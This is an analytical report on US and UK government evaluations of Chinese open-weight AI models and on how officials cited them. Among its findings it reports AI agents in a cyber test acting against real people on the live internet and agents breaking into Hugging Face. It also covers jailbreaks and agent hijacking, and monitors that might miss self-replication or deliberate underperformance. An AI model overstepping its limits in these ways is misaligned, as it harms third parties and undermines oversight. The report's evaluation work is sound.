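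Downloads are a rough measure, since one company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, and an automated system can download it every night. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. People can cite the 1,000% figure as evidence that Chinese models are spreading, or the first-month figures as evidence that American open-weight models are ahead.

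### The criticisms

The most detailed attack came from Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored AI models and so has a stake in open weights. His essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Some of the essay misreads the evaluation. For instance, Hartford complained that CAISI claimed DeepSeek costs more per token, but CAISI compared costs at a similar level of performance. But four of his objections deserve an answer.

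Hartford wanted the comparison to include Llama, Mistral and other open models, as well as older American ones, because he suspected that weak safeguards come with open models in general and with smaller safety budgets. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which Hartford himself thinks is easy to jailbreak. However, the press release doesn't separately report the security results for gpt-oss, which would test his explanation. Older models are less relevant, since an official choosing software in late 2025 has no reason to care how GPT-3 did in 2020. Hartford's criticism therefore doesn't change the size of the gap, but it undermines any claim that the gap exists because DeepSeek is Chinese.

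People can use DeepSeek through the company's app, which sends their data to China, or run the model on their own machines, which sends no data. Hartford accused NIST of conflating the two. According to Ticong, CAISI ran the weights itself, though this can only be true of the open-weight models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI's findings on hijacking therefore apply wherever someone runs DeepSeek without extra protection. They provide no evidence about how DeepSeek handles data on its servers, and Hartford is right that CAISI reported no spyware or backdoor.

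American companies can put filters around the models they host, so CAISI may have compared DeepSeek's bare model with American models plus their filters. Customers do get the models in those forms, but anyone who runs DeepSeek behind a good filter should expect a smaller gap than CAISI found. In 2026, CAISI addressed a related worry, that it might set up a downloaded model badly, by first reproducing one of DeepSeek's own published scores for V4 Pro.

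Outsiders cannot rerun CAISI's private benchmarks, and Hartford called this "advocacy research". The usual defence of private benchmarks is that public test questions end up in training data, so a model can do well on them without having the skill. CAISI's V4 Pro results are the best support for that defence. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, V4 Pro scored 74% and the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

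That pattern is consistent with public scores overstating V4 Pro's ability, but it would also appear if PortBench were harder and so separated the models more. CAISI wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand rather than picking them by their results, and it promised a fuller description of PortBench. The objection is weaker for the 2025 evaluation, because V3.1's biggest shortfalls in the table above are on CVE-Bench and Cybench, which are both public.

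CAISI tested both DeepSeek's and American models for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives, but it did not test any model for American ones. It left these out because the Commerce Department had told it to look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems, not for a scientific reason. The results support the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat CCP narratives more often than American models do, but they don't show that American models are politically neutral or that DeepSeek's are more biased overall.

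### How far behind, in months

By 2026 CAISI was summarizing Chinese models with a single figure. Its April evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. GLM-5.2 followed two months later, and in July AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking.

CAISI's figure comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and it assumes that

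probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, give or take 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI converted V4 Pro's score into a lag in months by finding the American model with similar ability, GPT-5, and counting back to its release.

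AISI used no such model. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. A technically minded beginner could do 18 of them, while the eight hardest need an expert with ten years' experience. It also ran the 32-step cyber range from the Kimi K3 test ten times per model. It then looked for the closed model with the most similar results.

| Open-weight model | Evaluator | Tests | Closest match | Lag |
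|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Its own choice of benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Cyber range | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
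| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Five fields combined | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

The two institutes hardly disagree when they test the same model on the same skill. CAISI (2026) and AISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Their figures of "eight months" and "4 to 7 months" differ mostly because CAISI tested V4 Pro across five fields, while AISI's range is based only on the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a newer and stronger model. V4 Pro's result on the cyber range falls outside AISI's headline figure.

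The institutes also grouped models differently. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, while AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, so the two comparisons were largely the same. If an American company released the best open-weight model, that would narrow AISI's gap without changing CAISI's.

The eight-month figure is an average across fields where V4 Pro had nearly caught up and fields where it was well behind, and weighting the five fields differently would change it. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, within three points of GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, it scored 46%, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. The hacking result is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on its one hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks.

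Even when everyone agrees on the tests, a lag measured in months depends on how fast the frontier is rising as well as on the difference in ability. If an open-weight model is 200 points behind, the lag is eight months when the frontier has been rising by 25 points a month, and four months when it has been rising by 50. This matters for AISI's most quotable claim, that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. AISI observed that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen in April 2026, and warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat them. GLM-5.2 quickly reached the level of a February model, but by then the best closed models were far past that level, so the gap in ability may have grown while the lag in months fell. Outsiders also cannot check the narrowing,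 because the 2025 figures came from internal tests and AISI had not published an analysis of the gap before.

AISI's figure suits its question, which was how long defenders have before attackers can get today's best hacking tools without safeguards. For that purpose, the strongest open-weight model and the shortest credible lag matter more than the averages. AISI thought its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had made no special effort to elicit their best performance. If so, defenders may have a little less time than the published range.

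## How officials used the DeepSeek evaluation

Members of Congress had asked the Commerce Department to study Chinese AI months before CAISI published anything on DeepSeek. On 23 May 2025 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged Commerce to focus its AI institute on the subject. They called DeepSeek's release of R1 a wake-up call, according to the committee's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department* (2025). Eleven days later, Lutnick announced the reorganisation that created CAISI.

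### The commission

The White House issued its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with two instructions that led to the DeepSeek evaluation. Both are in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. In a passage on free speech, the White House told CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". In a later passage on national security, it told CAISI to work with security agencies on vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, and to assess the capabilities and adoption of those systems. It did not say whether to publish the security results.

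Seven Republican senators, among them Ted Budd of North Carolina, sent Lutnick a longer list of questions in a letter of 1 August (U.S. Senate, 2025). They asked about backdoors in models like R1, Americans' data reaching China or its military, and Chinese developers' access to restricted chips. They also asked how Lutnick would use CAISI to investigate harm from applications that American companies build on R1.

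CAISI's key findings answer part of the last question and almost none of the others, because they don't cover data flows, military links or chips.

### Lutnick's statement against the findings

Lutnick made his statement in the press release and, in slightly different form, in a post on X. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) quoted the post. Lutnick began by correctly crediting the Action Plan, which had commissioned the work. The rest of the statement has less and less to do with what CAISI measured.

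Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." This is true of hacking and software engineering, where he added on X that the gap was widest. But the two sides were nearly level on academic multiple-choice questions, and among open-weight models DeepSeek was ahead on most of the published tests. "Dominates" also fits poorly with NIST's finding that DeepSeek had helped to drive a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models.

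**"This weakness isn't just technical."** The results on party narratives support this claim, although the differences were small in English. The hijacking results also support it, in that a hijacked agent can do real damage to its user.

The statement "Relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" goes well past the evidence. CAISI tested three models from one Chinese company, but "foreign" also includes French and Canadian models, which it did not test. NIST wrote more cautiously that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. The risk also depends on how the model is used. A company that lets a DeepSeek agent read incoming email has good reason to worry about hijacking, while one that uses the model offline to tidy its own meeting notes has much less. "Shortsighted" is a judgement about industrial policy, which benchmark scores cannot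 confirm.

On X, Lutnick also warned against letting adversaries "control AI", but CAISI did not test for control. DeepSeek cannot switch off or change a model that someone has already downloaded. A hidden backdoor would give someone in China a kind of control, but CAISI did not report finding one.

Lutnick's department had taken its position on DeepSeek well before September. Some Commerce bureaus had banned it from government devices by March 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by Fidelity (*US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*). By that summer the department had reportedly drafted rules to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models (The Decoder, *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*). Lutnick's statement is therefore best read as a symbolic use of the evaluation, although he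 did have actual results to cite.

In June 2025 a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman dismissed as "slander and smear" a report that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry rejected American claims that Chinese developers had copied American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Neither reply concerned CAISI's evaluation. A general denial would do little to discredit that evaluation, because disputing its jailbreak figures means running the jailbreak again and getting a different number.

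### Restrictions before and after the evaluation

Governments began restricting DeepSeek in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its results. Most of the foreign entries in the table come from a Reuters round-up, Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). The sources for the December 2025 law are AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* and a summary by Legis1. The other American entries come from National Law Review's *Three States Ban DeepSeek Use*, Tech.co's *NY State First To Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices* and BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*.

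| Date | Government or agency | Restriction | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Italy | Blocked the app | Too little information about its use of personal data | Insurance Journal |
| January 2025 | US Defense Information Systems Agency | Blocked the chatbot at the Pentagon | Reports that staff were using it on department devices | BGR |
| 31 January 2025 | Texas | Banned it from state devices | Data harvesting and Chinese infiltration of infrastructure | National Law Review |
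| Early February 2025 | Australia | Banned it from government devices | Security risk | Insurance Journal |
| February 2025 | Taiwan | Banned it in government departments | Security risk, censorship, data reaching China | Insurance Journal |
| February 2025 | South Korea's industry ministry | Blocked staff access temporarily | Security | Insurance Journal |
| February to April 2025 | South Korea's data protection authority | Suspended new downloads | DeepSeek had not followed some personal data rules | Insurance Journal |
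| By February 2025 | New York | Banned it from state devices and networks | Surveillance, censorship, data harvesting, theft of technology secrets | Tech.co |
| June 2025 | A German data protection commissioner | Asked Apple and Google to remove the app | Data safety | Insurance Journal |
| July 2025 | Czech Republic | Banned all DeepSeek services in public administration | Data security | Insurance Journal |
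| July 2025 | Netherlands | Barred civil servants from using the app | Policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes | Insurance Journal |
| **30 September 2025** | **CAISI** | **Published its evaluation** | | |
| 18 December 2025 | US Congress | Ordered DeepSeek off Pentagon and intelligence systems, and barred defence contractors from using it on Pentagon contracts | None in section 1532, which covers the Pentagon and contractors | AGORA, Legis1 |

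The table omits Virginia, Iowa, Tennessee and other states that also acted, but it shows that the first eleven restrictions came before the evaluation, which therefore cannot have caused them. The evaluation would not have helped much to justify them either. Most of these governments were worried about data or about security in general, and CAISI had no evidence about what DeepSeek does with users' data. Only Taiwan and New York cited censorship, which CAISI did measure, and no government in the table cited hijacking or jailbreaks.

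The December law is the only decision that came late enough for the evaluation to have influenced it. President Trump signed it on 18 December, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Members of Congress could have read CAISI's results while negotiating the text, but section 1532 does not mention them, and its design suggests that Congress did not base the ban on the scores. The section bans every present and future model from DeepSeek and from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. Even a later DeepSeek model that resisted every hijacking attempt would be illegal on Pentagon systems, while a weaker model from another Chinese company would be allowed unless the Secretary of Defense chose to exclude it. If lawmakers had been relying on test results, they would more likely have written a standard that a model could pass or fail.

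The Pentagon had also blocked the chatbot eleven months earlier, so part of the law confirmed an existing ban. The new part was the rule for contractors. A draft from before 30 September without that rule, or a member's account of the negotiations, would be good evidence that the evaluation made a difference.

Commerce did not use a stronger measure available to it, the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. In 2025 a committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the list. The administration held off to avoid raising tensions with China, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In July 2026 officials were again discussing a possible ban on the most advanced Chinese models, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) traced the renewed interest to the arrival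 of Kimi K3, a new competitor. Kimi K3 seems to have done more than the evaluation to restart the debate.

### Citations in Congress

Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, quickly used the evaluation to promote the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, telling Axios in October 2025 that he hoped it would win the bill more support from both parties. He and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer had introduced the bill in February, and in March they had argued to state governors that DeepSeek's users were handing contracts and financial records to the Chinese Communist Party. CAISI's results do not address that claim and were published after the bill was introduced, so they could help LaHood win votes but could not have been his reason for writing the bill.

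A footnote from April 2026 shows how officials can stretch a finding when they reuse it. The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models. Their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and Moolenaar, wrote to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They said federal testing had found that "leading PRC models" repeated party narratives far more often than American ones, and cited the DeepSeek press release.

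CAISI had tested only DeepSeek's models in that evaluation. It had since tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the company the chairmen were asking about, but they did not cite that work. They also chose the finding that matters least for a programming tool and left out the hijacking results, which were in the same press release, even though a hijacked agent that edits a company's code can do serious harm. They relied on an article on the blogging site Medium for the spread of Chinese models, although CAISI had published download figures.

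On the same day they wrote to Airbnb, which uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service. In that letter they supported the point about censorship with the Select Committee's own 2025 report on DeepSeek, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. That report covered user data, links to Chinese state-affiliated companies and the chips DeepSeek had used, as summarised in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report*. Officials therefore had an alternative to CAISI's evaluation that better fitted the complaints most governments were making.

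In June, Budd (2026) accurately cited the evaluation as finding "significant security vulnerabilities" in DeepSeek's models. He used it as an example of why CAISI's work was useful when he asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, and he did not ask for a ban. Khanna's letter that August had a similar purpose. He used the Action Plan's instruction on censorship to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing such results.

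In a July letter to Lutnick, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, proposed extending the Pentagon's ban to more Chinese models and barring contractors across the whole government from using them (Cotton 2026). He cited Booz Allen, a consulting firm, for the claim that Chinese models write less secure code for American users. He cited the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on how open models and Chinese manufacturing strengthen each other, for the claim that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. He did not cite CAISI. He also wrote that backdoors may be hidden in these models and that auditing offers only limited assurance. An evaluation is of little use to someone who believes that, because a good result would not reassure him.

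Committee hearings may contain further citations. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes a March 2026 hearing on Chinese AI and robotics at which witnesses warned of vulnerabilities and surveillance, but it does not specify their evidence.

### Whether it mattered anyway

The best argument that the evaluation mattered is that it gave officials better evidence to cite. In an August 2025 letter, Budd and his colleagues backed their claims about DeepSeek's safety with a Wall Street Journal reporter's experiments on R1 and a security company's discovery of an exposed database. In a June 2026 letter, he could cite a government test that had put American models through the same attacks. That comparison matters because getting one model to misbehave doesn't show that it is worse than its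 competitors.

The early bans kept an app off government phones but did not stop American companies from downloading Chinese models and running them in American data centres. Complaints about data are weaker there, but the evaluation's hijacking results still apply. The administration reportedly considered, among other options, an order imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. CAISI's evidence would support such a rule better than it supported any of the restrictions in the table, although it would also support the same rule for an American model that was just as easy to hijack.

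But officials were already moving in this direction before CAISI published its evaluation. The seven senators had asked about applications built on R1 two months earlier, so the evaluation gave them evidence for a worry they already had. By 2026 Cotton and the two House chairmen were pressing hardest on Chinese models inside American products, and none of them used the security results in these letters. Budd's second letter is reasonable evidence of conceptual use by one senator, because he had earlier asked whether these models were vulnerable and then wrote as though he had an answer.

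## British trend figures in ministers' statements and answers

British ministers have relied more on a trend across unnamed models than on scores for named models like those the DeepSeek evaluation gave American officials. The AI Security Institute (AISI) at first shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It did not publish an overview until 18 December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. By then ministers had been citing the trend for ten months, including in reply to people who wanted binding law on the most powerful models.

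### How AISI built the trend lines

AISI usually ran each task ten times on each model, then averaged the tasks' success rates to get the model's score. It calculated the margin of error by measuring how much those rates varied from task to task and dividing that by the square root of the number of tasks. Adding new tasks therefore narrows the margin, but running the same tasks more often does little to narrow it.

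AISI then plotted each model at its release date and drew a line through the best score so far. If four models came out in turn and scored 10%, 30%, 25% and 50%, the line would run 10, 30, 30, 50. It can never fall. It suits readers who want to know what the most capable model can do, but it doesn't show how a typical model performs.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% in late 2023 | About 50% in 2025 |
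| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour by mid-2025 |
| Expert time needed to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a system released six months later |

The third row is the source of the claim that the length of cyber tasks was doubling about every eight months. Length here means the time a human expert would need, which AISI took from experts' estimates. Doubling every eight months multiplies length about 11-fold over the roughly 28 months from early 2023 to mid-2025, for example from six minutes to 68. AISI called eight months an estimated upper bound, so the real doubling time could be shorter.

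AISI added that it might be underestimating the models because it did not always build custom software around them or give them as much computing power as they could use.

### What a reader cannot check

The report did not name any model or company, because AISI wanted to show trends and not to compare developers. This makes even simple figures hard to interpret. In December 2024, AISI reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46% on its apprentice-level tasks. A year later, it gave a figure of about 50% for the best models. Progress at this level may have slowed after 2024, or AISI may have replaced the tasks with harder ones. If the report had named Sonnet, readers could have checked whether its score had changed between the two publications.

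The 40-fold jailbreak figure has a bigger problem because it compares two systems, and a reader cannot tell whether they came from the same company. Testers needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, but they needed more than seven hours to jailbreak the second and had to invent a new technique. AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of protection that several companies had added. It also reports that two recent models from different providers took very different amounts of time to jailbreak for the same kind of request, so a large gap can come from one company putting in more effort than another.

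Parliament also cannot find out which companies cooperate. After Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would not say, writing in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the government gives no "running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities. That is a fair reason to keep a particular model's weak points secret, but to judge whether voluntary testing works, MPs need to know whether any large developer has stayed out of it.

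### The press release and the revised figure

The UK government announced the report in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which repeated most of the figures accurately. However, it described the jailbreak result as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", without mentioning that the result concerned biological misuse and covered only two systems. Computer Weekly, a trade publication, then reported an increase across "multiple model generations".

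Some of the other changes made the findings sound milder. AISI's expert-level cyber tasks typically require more than ten years' experience, but the government wrote "up to 10 years". The government also wrote that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. AISI's narrower finding was that it had no evidence of models copying themselves or deliberately doing badly on tests without being told to, and it warned that its monitors might miss such behaviour. It had also found jailbreaks that made every system it tested give harmful answers.

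AISI wrote that nobody should read the report as a forecast, and the press release repeated the point. Less than four weeks later, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an MP that the report "outlines how frontier AI risks are expected to develop in the future".

In May 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its headline doubling time for task length from eight months to 4.7 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At the new rate task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with a little under threefold at the old one. AISI had reached the new estimate internally in February, so the government knew of the much faster trend for about three months before publishing it.

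The new estimate starts in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, while the older trend seems to go back to 2023. The new estimate also measures the length of task that models complete 80% of the time instead of half the time, but this difference matters less, because AISI's earlier estimate was eight months at both levels. Leaving out any single model keeps the new figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the speed-up does not depend on any one model.

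Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, including the new estimate, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them on every attempt, so AISI could not use the tasks to find the models' limits. By then, models had also completed AISI's simulated network attacks, a kind of task that it had described in December as still difficult for them.

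### Kyle's speech in Munich

Kyle gave more detail in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* in February 2025 than in his letter to the Commons committee ten days later. He introduced his evidence with "Our research shows" and said that models had performed at PhD level on chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. He was citing results, but listeners could not check them at the time.

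The Trends Report later supported both claims. The AI Security Institute wrote that models first beat experts on its biology questions at the beginning of 2024. The experts had scored 38% on those questions and 48% on the chemistry questions, so "PhD-level" meant answering fewer than half of a very hard set correctly. Knowing the answers is also only one part of making a weapon.

Kyle gave reasons other than the results for the decisions he announced. He said the new name would match what most people expected of such an institute, and that models from every country should be tested because a security risk is a risk wherever it comes from. The results he cited concerned chemistry, biology and safeguards, so they do not explain the new criminal misuse team either. On AI-generated child abuse images, he quoted the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, which had seen reports quadruple in a year.

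In the same speech, Kyle called current safeguards insufficient and said that losing control of advanced AI could be catastrophic. He then assured companies that AISI's testing was "not a barrier to market access".

### The same trend as an answer to calls for law

An MP asked the government to assess how mandatory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered on 28 October without assessing mandatory testing. He said that AISI tested models with leading developers on a voluntary basis and had tested more than 30. He added that AISI's findings showed "a clear upward trend" in capabilities over the previous 18 months. This is a weak citation of a result because it gives the direction of the trend but no figure.

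Kyle had used nearly the same sentence to warn an audience about danger, while Narayan used it to show that the government was already monitoring AI. The trend supports either purpose, because rapid improvement in models is a reason both to value a good testing body and to give it legal powers.

Ministers seem to have copied the wording from one text to the next. The 18 months Kyle cited began in August 2023, and those Narayan cited began in April 2024. On 26 January 2026, a minister told the Lords about a sharp rise "over the past 18 months", according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes the record of debates. That period began in July 2024. The claim may be true of all three periods, but by January the minister could have cited the published figures. The count of "over 30" models also stayed the same from October 2025 to June 2026, although AISI kept testing new models.

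In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied on 28 April that AI has many applications and that "the vast majority" of systems should therefore be regulated at the point of use. He mentioned AISI as the body that builds the evidence for government decisions, but cited no evidence from it. His reason for the government's position, the breadth of AI's uses, did not depend on AISI's testing and did not address the question, which was about a small number of dangerous systems.

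Narayan's January answer, in which he treated the Trends Report as a forecast, was a reply to an MP who had asked about a threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger government action. The 2024 joint reports had no such threshold. Narayan wrote that DSIT does not set thresholds in areas that belong to other departments, and that four other departments manage the risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, including by defining thresholds. He did not say whether they had set any.

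On 3 February a minister told the Lords that AISI tests models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, and had run more than 30 such tests in the previous couple of months (Westminster Brief, 2026). That figure appears to misstate the 30 models tested since 2023. The Trends Report shows that the best models' success rate on simplified versions of the steps needed for self-replication rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, but it does not set a level at which anyone should act.

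### Early access to Mythos and Fable

On 16 June 2026, peers questioned a minister about the two Anthropic models that the American government had just forced offline. In the exchange, published as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister mentioned AISI as proof that Britain was "not a bystander", saying it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release.

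A peer then said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, a result the minister had left out. The peer said these included weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the account and answered that sector regulators were best placed to know the risks.

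The minister did connect the tests to one action. The government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their networks, to issue advice to companies and regulators because of the risks that the models, "Mythos in particular", might pose. This is the closest any of these statements comes to giving AISI's work as a reason for a decision. It does not prove that the tests led to the advice, because Anthropic had itself announced that Mythos was a significant advance in hacking, and the government might have issued the advice without any test. The minister also said that basic precautions would blunt much of the threat. Advice to take such precautions hardly depends on a particular test score.

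### The case for and against a binding law

Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers now argue instead that regulators who know each sector can best judge how AI is used there, since the same model can draft a letter, screen job applicants or look for flaws in software. Data protection, equality and online safety laws already apply to many of these uses. In December 2025 Narayan told MPs that risk arises at the point of use and that action is most feasible there, according to *AI Safety* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes debates. A month later Lord Leong told the Lords that one bill could hardly cover everything and might miss something, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

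No sector regulator oversees the developers themselves, so ministers use AISI to fill the gap. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, credits close collaboration with the laboratories for AISI's 30 tests and calls this collaboration "the best way to proceed". In a June debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), she said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of AISI's findings.

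Lloyd's argument depends mostly on that claim. If companies fix what testers find, a legal duty to do so would add less. But she did not describe any of the changes, and readers cannot check for them because the report names no models. Her argument also depends on companies sharing less with an institute that could block their products. This is plausible while access is voluntary, but a law could make it compulsory.

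The critics include Anneliese Dodds, an MP in the governing Labour Party. In December 2025 she called for mandatory evaluations before release. In May 2026 she pointed out that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. Narayan replied that many of those images were already illegal. Both points are fair, but the law he described applies after the harm has happened. Grok is also a poor test of AISI, because AISI's priorities do not include sexualised images of adults and Narayan had refused to say whether xAI gave the institute early access.

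Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked Leong whether regulating the users of AI gave its developers "a free pass". Leong answered that AI has many levels, from infrastructure to data to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. The manifesto had already specified which level to regulate, although Leong's point is a reasonable objection to a law about all AI. Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposes a single AI regulator and prefers a short bill giving duties to existing regulators. He asked Lloyd why the government had dropped its commitment, and she repeated the case for sector regulators without explaining what had changed.

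Critics have also cited AISI's work. In the January debate a peer quoted its warning about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" and asked ministers to start talking to other countries about safety controls. That warning describes a worst case, and the Trends Report contains better evidence for critics. AISI found that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts in, and that more capable models are not reliably better protected. If effort varies this much when it is voluntary, a legal minimum would raise the protection of the weakest models.

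The same report gives reasons to expect less from such a law. A legal minimum would do little about open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, and the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly. AISI therefore expects good safeguards on the leading models to delay misuse but not prevent it, which would give defenders time to prepare. A law on developers would provide some of that time, but Britain would still need the better network defences that ministers were already urging companies to adopt.

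In July 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate if it found gaps in the law, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Fable case looks like such a gap, because on the peer's account AISI found a serious weakness before launch and nobody in Britain could require Anthropic to fix it. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into the website Hugging Face. The Prime Minister's statement in November still left independent testing up to the companies.

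## British cyber tests and the August 2026 incident report

Within eight days of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, AISI reported tests in which the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that no earlier model had finished. This gave ministers a result for a named model, which AISI's Trends Report had not provided. Ministers and regulators cited AISI's cyber results through the spring and summer. In August AISI had to publish an awkward account of how AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people on the live internet.

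### The 32-step network attack

AISI calls the simulated network The Last Ones and later used it in the Kimi K3 test. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps fall into nine milestones. The agent surveys the network, exploits a weakness, steals login details, uses them to reach other machines, and takes unfamiliar programs apart to learn how they work.

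AISI's short hacking tasks test such skills one at a time. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The range also requires an agent to sustain its work through a task that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and finished three times in ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. In May the AI Security Institute added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had supplied after the April tests.

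| Model | Completed the attack | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

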